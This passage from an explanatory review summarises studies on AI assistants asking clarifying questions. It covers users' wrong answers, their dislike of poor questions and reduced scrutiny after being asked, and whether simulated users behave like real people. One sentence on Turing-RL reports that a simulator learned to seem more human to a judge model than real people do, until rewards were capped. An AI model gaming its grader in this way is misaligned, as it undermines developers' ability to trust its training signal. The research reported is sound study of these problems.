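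During training, the model earned a point for each want the user newly recognised and lost up to one point for a long reply. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for uncovering wants, compared with 39.0 for the original model with a prompt to help users explore. It did this by switching between offering options and developing one of them, whereas the original without that prompt mostly kept revising a single draft. CollabLLM, which had learned to ask clarifying questions, did slightly worse than the Llama model it came from. The test's design partly explains this result, because the simulated user can't answer open questions about wants it hasn't recognised.

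Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and original models was one person. Some participants felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options "overwhelming", or complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

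Drafts can also influence what people end up wanting. Kim and colleagues assume that users already lean towards something and the model helps them find it, but they acknowledge that the assistant has more influence over a user with no direction. They found a real change of mind in only 4 of the 75 conversations. That doesn't show that the drafts had little influence, since someone who accepted the first decent suggestion wouldn't have changed their mind either. They also note that people find it hard to move away from a polished draft, which is a good reason to offer several rough ones.

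### Wrong and careless answers

Even people who have the information sometimes answer wrongly. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had people search for a product in an online shop. Participants read a description of the product, which then disappeared, and answered questions about whether particular features were relevant to it. They could say yes, no or not sure, and stop at any time. The system corrected one group's wrong answers before using them, but used the other group's answers unchanged.

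| | Wrong answers replaced | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Questions answered per product (median) | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

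Wrong answers seem to make later questions worse. When the system acted on wrong answers, people answered twice as many questions and more of them gave up. People took about as long over wrong answers as over right ones, so response time did little to identify the wrong ones. A few questions drew mostly wrong answers, probably because their wording was unclear, so better wording might prevent some errors.

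*Learning to Ask* (2024) found similar rates among 26 people in another product search, with 12% of answers wrong and 11% unsure. In both studies, people were looking for a target product they had not chosen themselves, so the errors are better evidence about memory and attention than about how well people know their own tastes.

If users answered as unreliably as Zou and colleagues' second group, asking about fiscal quarters in the quarterly-report example would be half as useful. Five such answers would have about a 50% chance of including a mistake, if the errors were independent. A mistake could then lead a system such as BED-LLM to rule out the right candidate, because it discards every candidate that conflicts with an answer.

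### Questions people ignore or dislike

Search engines provide the best evidence of people declining to answer. Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues report in *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* that only about 17% of the query and clarifying question pairs in a large Bing dataset drew any engagement. These users lose nothing by ignoring a question, because the search results are on the same page. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a system that only speaks may not be able to present results alongside a question, so it has to decide each time whether to ask or answer. Similarly, a chat assistant that replies with only a question gives the user no results to use instead.

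People are choosy about which questions they answer. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found that generic questions such as "What would you like to know about…?" were common on Bing but drew relatively little engagement. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) also found specific questions more effective than generic ones, and short, ambiguous searches gained the most from clarification. Since people can stop answering at any point, the most useful question should come first, but training with impatient simulated users hasn't made models better at asking it first.

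A poor clarifying question can leave users less satisfied than no question. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web on topics such as the city of Bellevue, Washington. For that topic, a good question asked which Bellevue they meant and listed five, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People who saw no questions rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5 on average. The average was also 3.33 for sessions in which one good question followed another, but it was 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one and 2.97 when one poor question followed another.

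These differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings. The comparison with no questions is also uneven, because only users who searched at least twice could get two questions, and longer searches may be more frustrating anyway. But an earlier study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones did harm.

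### Do questions make people less careful?

Answering a few well-chosen questions in chat seems to be little trouble for users. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described what they wanted in their feed either by writing it down or by answering a language model's questions. Answering questions took longer but no more mental effort, and the people who wrote their own descriptions felt slightly more rushed and frustrated. One said they "didn't know what to write at first".

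In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious drawback. They gave 180 people everyday decisions with firm requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions before answering, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement. One of those two recommended a lock that was suited to self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive.

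Only 17% of those who got questions felt that responding to them took extra effort. They were more satisfied and felt better understood than people who got no questions. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39%.

They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% against 61%. The gap between correct and flawed answers was about the same in both groups (24 and 22 points), so the questions made people readier to accept both kinds but don't seem to have made them worse at telling good answers from bad. This is partly a benefit, because the answers fitted their preferences better and they had less to change, but it also means that more mistakes get through.

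The mistakes people missed were mostly in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in those parts and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. People may feel that the assistant has dealt with a subject once it has asked about it, or they may look less closely at a recommendation that matches what they just said. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and participants didn't have to use the lock they chose. Zheng and colleagues suggest assistants should run extra checks on the parts of an answer that their questions covered.

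## Do results from simulated users hold for real people?

Results from simulated users often correctly show whether a method helps, but they are unreliable for judging how much it helps and which people it helps. This limitation affects much of the evidence on clarification, because a language model played the user in most of the experiments.

### How a simulated user works

A user simulator is usually an ordinary chat model with a prompt that describes a role. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested one whose prompt includes the line "You are role-playing as a human USER" and an instruction not to be too detailed. The prompt also includes the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. In the quarterly-report example, the employee's goal would be to get figures for August to October. The simulator reads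 its prompt and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message. It repeats this until it signals that it has finished or reaches a limit.

Simulated users are easier to deal with than people. The whole goal stays in the prompt, so it is always available to the simulator, and answering another question takes no effort. Developers have also trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant, which tends to make it explicit and polite in any role. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o wrote about 90 words per message when it played a maths student, compared with 16 for people.

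In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulators attempt the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The simulators tended to reveal more about their circumstances than real users did, and gave much more positive feedback. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659, or 2,102 when its prompt described a person suited to the task. A simulator trained on real users' messages wrote only 90, so simulators can also write too little.

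### People and simulators on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of real and simulated users. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent was always GPT-5.2. 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and 31 language models played the same customers.

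In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. The return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty more often (14.6% against 7.3%), even when its instructions were clear, so an agent could misjudge when a customer needs help deciding.

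People also pushed back more bluntly than simulated users. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, one person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised for not knowing which booking was right. It still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one, which gave the agent no sign of its mistake.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues say that such simulators put the agent in "easy mode". That is probably part of the explanation, but the people were playing roles and may have misread their scripts. A real customer with a broken air purifier wouldn't need instructions to know what they wanted, so the agent may succeed more often with real customers than with role-players.

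Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey that people had completed after their conversations, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human, on a scale with only three options. Its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

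The benchmark's automatic score can't replace people's opinions either. It checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up exactly as expected. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. The agent may have found another acceptable solution in some of these conversations, but people may have been wrong about others, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

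### Can a better prompt fix this?

Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in their study: to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table shows the results on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
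| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages proposing a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The revised prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to reveal information, but it also made it too uncertain and even less emotional. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index where 100 is a perfect match. The first column also weakens the claim that simulators lack frustration, since people rarely expressed emotion in words the study could detect, and the ordinary simulator matched them.

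A stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulator. On the same index, across all the tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulators represent some groups of people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers could easily mistake a difference of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

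They then chose 18 of the tasks to cover six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of them. To compare the two kinds of user, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

average gap = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|, summed over the difficulty levels i,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level.

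With American participants, the average gap was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation. Part of this pattern follows from the method. Five failures out of five may reflect bad luck, and a success rate of zero can only stay the same or rise. But luck alone would tend to move the 60% tasks towards the overall average of 50%, not well below it.

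The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Simulation was therefore least accurate for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people.

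Seshadri and colleagues can't attribute these differences to dialect alone, because all the speakers of Standard American English they recruited were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black. They adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but other differences between the groups may remain.

A simulator can also match the overall success rate of real users while being wrong about tasks of a given difficulty. Speakers of Standard American English had almost the same overall success rate as simulated users (50.6% against 50.0%), but the two groups' rates differed by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels.

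The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, and the user alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. Simulation could therefore lead developers to work on how the agent carries out tasks when real customers more often need help explaining what they want.

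Changing the simulator's prompt had mixed effects. Limiting politeness reduced the average gap for Indian participants by 6.2 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulator a typical name and a city from each country improved the fit for India but worsened it for Kenya.

### The case for simulators

Simulators can still be useful for comparing assistants if they rank them as people would. To test this, Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on maths problems or documents. They then rebuilt the conversations with simulated users:

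1. GPT-4o reads a real conversation and writes a profile of the user. The profile can include what the person knows, what they want from the document, how long their messages are, and how they give feedback.
2. A simulator with this profile attempts the same task with an assistant.
3. Another copy of GPT-4o rates the assistant from 1 to 10, using the same criteria as the people.
4. Dou and colleagues average the ratings for each model at each level of difficulty or for each type of document, which gives 27 groups per task, and compare the order with people's.

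Profiles raised the agreement from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its agreement with people was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents, so some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rater rather than the simulated user.

These are good results for a method that costs about $0.10 per conversation, compared with $5 to $6.50 for people. But the profiles come from the conversations that the simulators are supposed to reproduce. A profile that describes a student as struggling may partly reflect a poor tutor, which would help the simulator predict that tutor's rating. The results don't show how well the profiles would predict people's ratings of a new assistant. People also rated most of the assistants about equally on documents, apart from two weak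 Phi-3 models, so the study provides little evidence about whether simulators can distinguish assistants of similar quality.

### Training simulators on human behaviour

Instead of describing a user in a prompt, developers can train a model to write what users write. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, call their method Turing-RL. A small Qwen model reads a person's past messages and the current conversation, then writes that person's next message. A judge model compares it with the real one and gives a score s from 1 (the real message seems more likely to be the person's) to 7 (the simulated one does). The reward is

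r = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6.

Scores above 5 earn nothing extra, because the model had otherwise learned to seem more human to the judge than real people do.

In a test with 360 people, participants picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. Random guessing would give 50%. But participants judged one message at a time, and a simulator could write convincing messages and still drift from the user's goal over a whole conversation. Wang and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether their simulators help improve assistants.

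In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to be difficult in realistic ways. They trained it first on millions of examples of human messages, then on the private thoughts that users had recorded for *ThoughtTrace*. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of behaviour at suitable moments, such as judging a reply by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements late, or failing to answer a clarifying question.

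Phan and colleagues report that MIMESIS, used as a simulated user, reproduces people's results on τ-bench with an average gap of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 is the simulator. This comparison may not be sound, because the 63.6% success rate they give for a GPT-5.5 agent with real people is exactly the rate Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the older figure, a simulator that matches it may make the tasks harder for the newer agent than real people would.

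### Do realistic simulators produce better assistants?

Phan and colleagues trained the same small agent with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the simulated user, then tested it in eight environments with nine simulators it hadn't been trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5. An additional training method that turned the simulator's private thoughts into advice for the agent raised the average to 31.1. But all the users in these tests were language models.

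Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen assistant, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people chatted with the assistants and chose between them.

People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is not a detectable improvement. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58% of the time. On an automated benchmark built from real conversations, the same two assistants beat the original 55% and 68% of the time, respectively. The order was the same as with people, but the gains looked larger.

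Training with a prompted simulator can work. The image-generation questioner of Pranav M R and colleagues learned from one and still did better with people. Realism seems to matter more in open-ended conversation. On the automated benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and not significant for maths or programming, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

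Making the simulator larger improved the trained assistant only when the simulator had learned from people. But Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, which learned from similar chat data, did badly as a simulated customer and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They attribute this to its difficulty following complex instructions.

### What can a simulated result establish?

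A simulated experiment can show that a method works under known conditions. Researchers can give two agents the same task and the same user, change one thing, and repeat the test thousands of times, which would be impractical with people. If an agent can't use a clear and truthful answer from a simulator, it is unlikely to do better with a vague answer from a person.

Simulators can also produce a rough ranking of assistants, especially if several different simulators agree. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-players did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-players. Testing assistants with simulators they hadn't been trained with therefore exposed the same weakness as the study with people.

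But testing two systems with the same simulator is fair only if the simulator's quirks affect both equally, and they may not if one system asks questions and the other guesses. A simulated user who never tires makes asking six questions look as good as asking one, while a simulated user who volunteers a detail like "fiscal quarters" in the first message makes asking look unnecessary. The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* was unusually reliable, so the gain from asking is probably larger there than it would be with real clients. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues compared agents that could ask questions with agents that couldn't, so the size of this bias is unknown.

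Only tests with real people can show how many questions users will tolerate, how often they answer wrongly, whether they are satisfied, and whether the system works equally well for different groups. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. They also advise testing a simulator on conversations from people whose conversations weren't used to improve it.

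The smaller set can't be very small if the agents have similar success rates. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 350 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, that many conversations would cost roughly $2,000 per agent with people and $35 with simulators.
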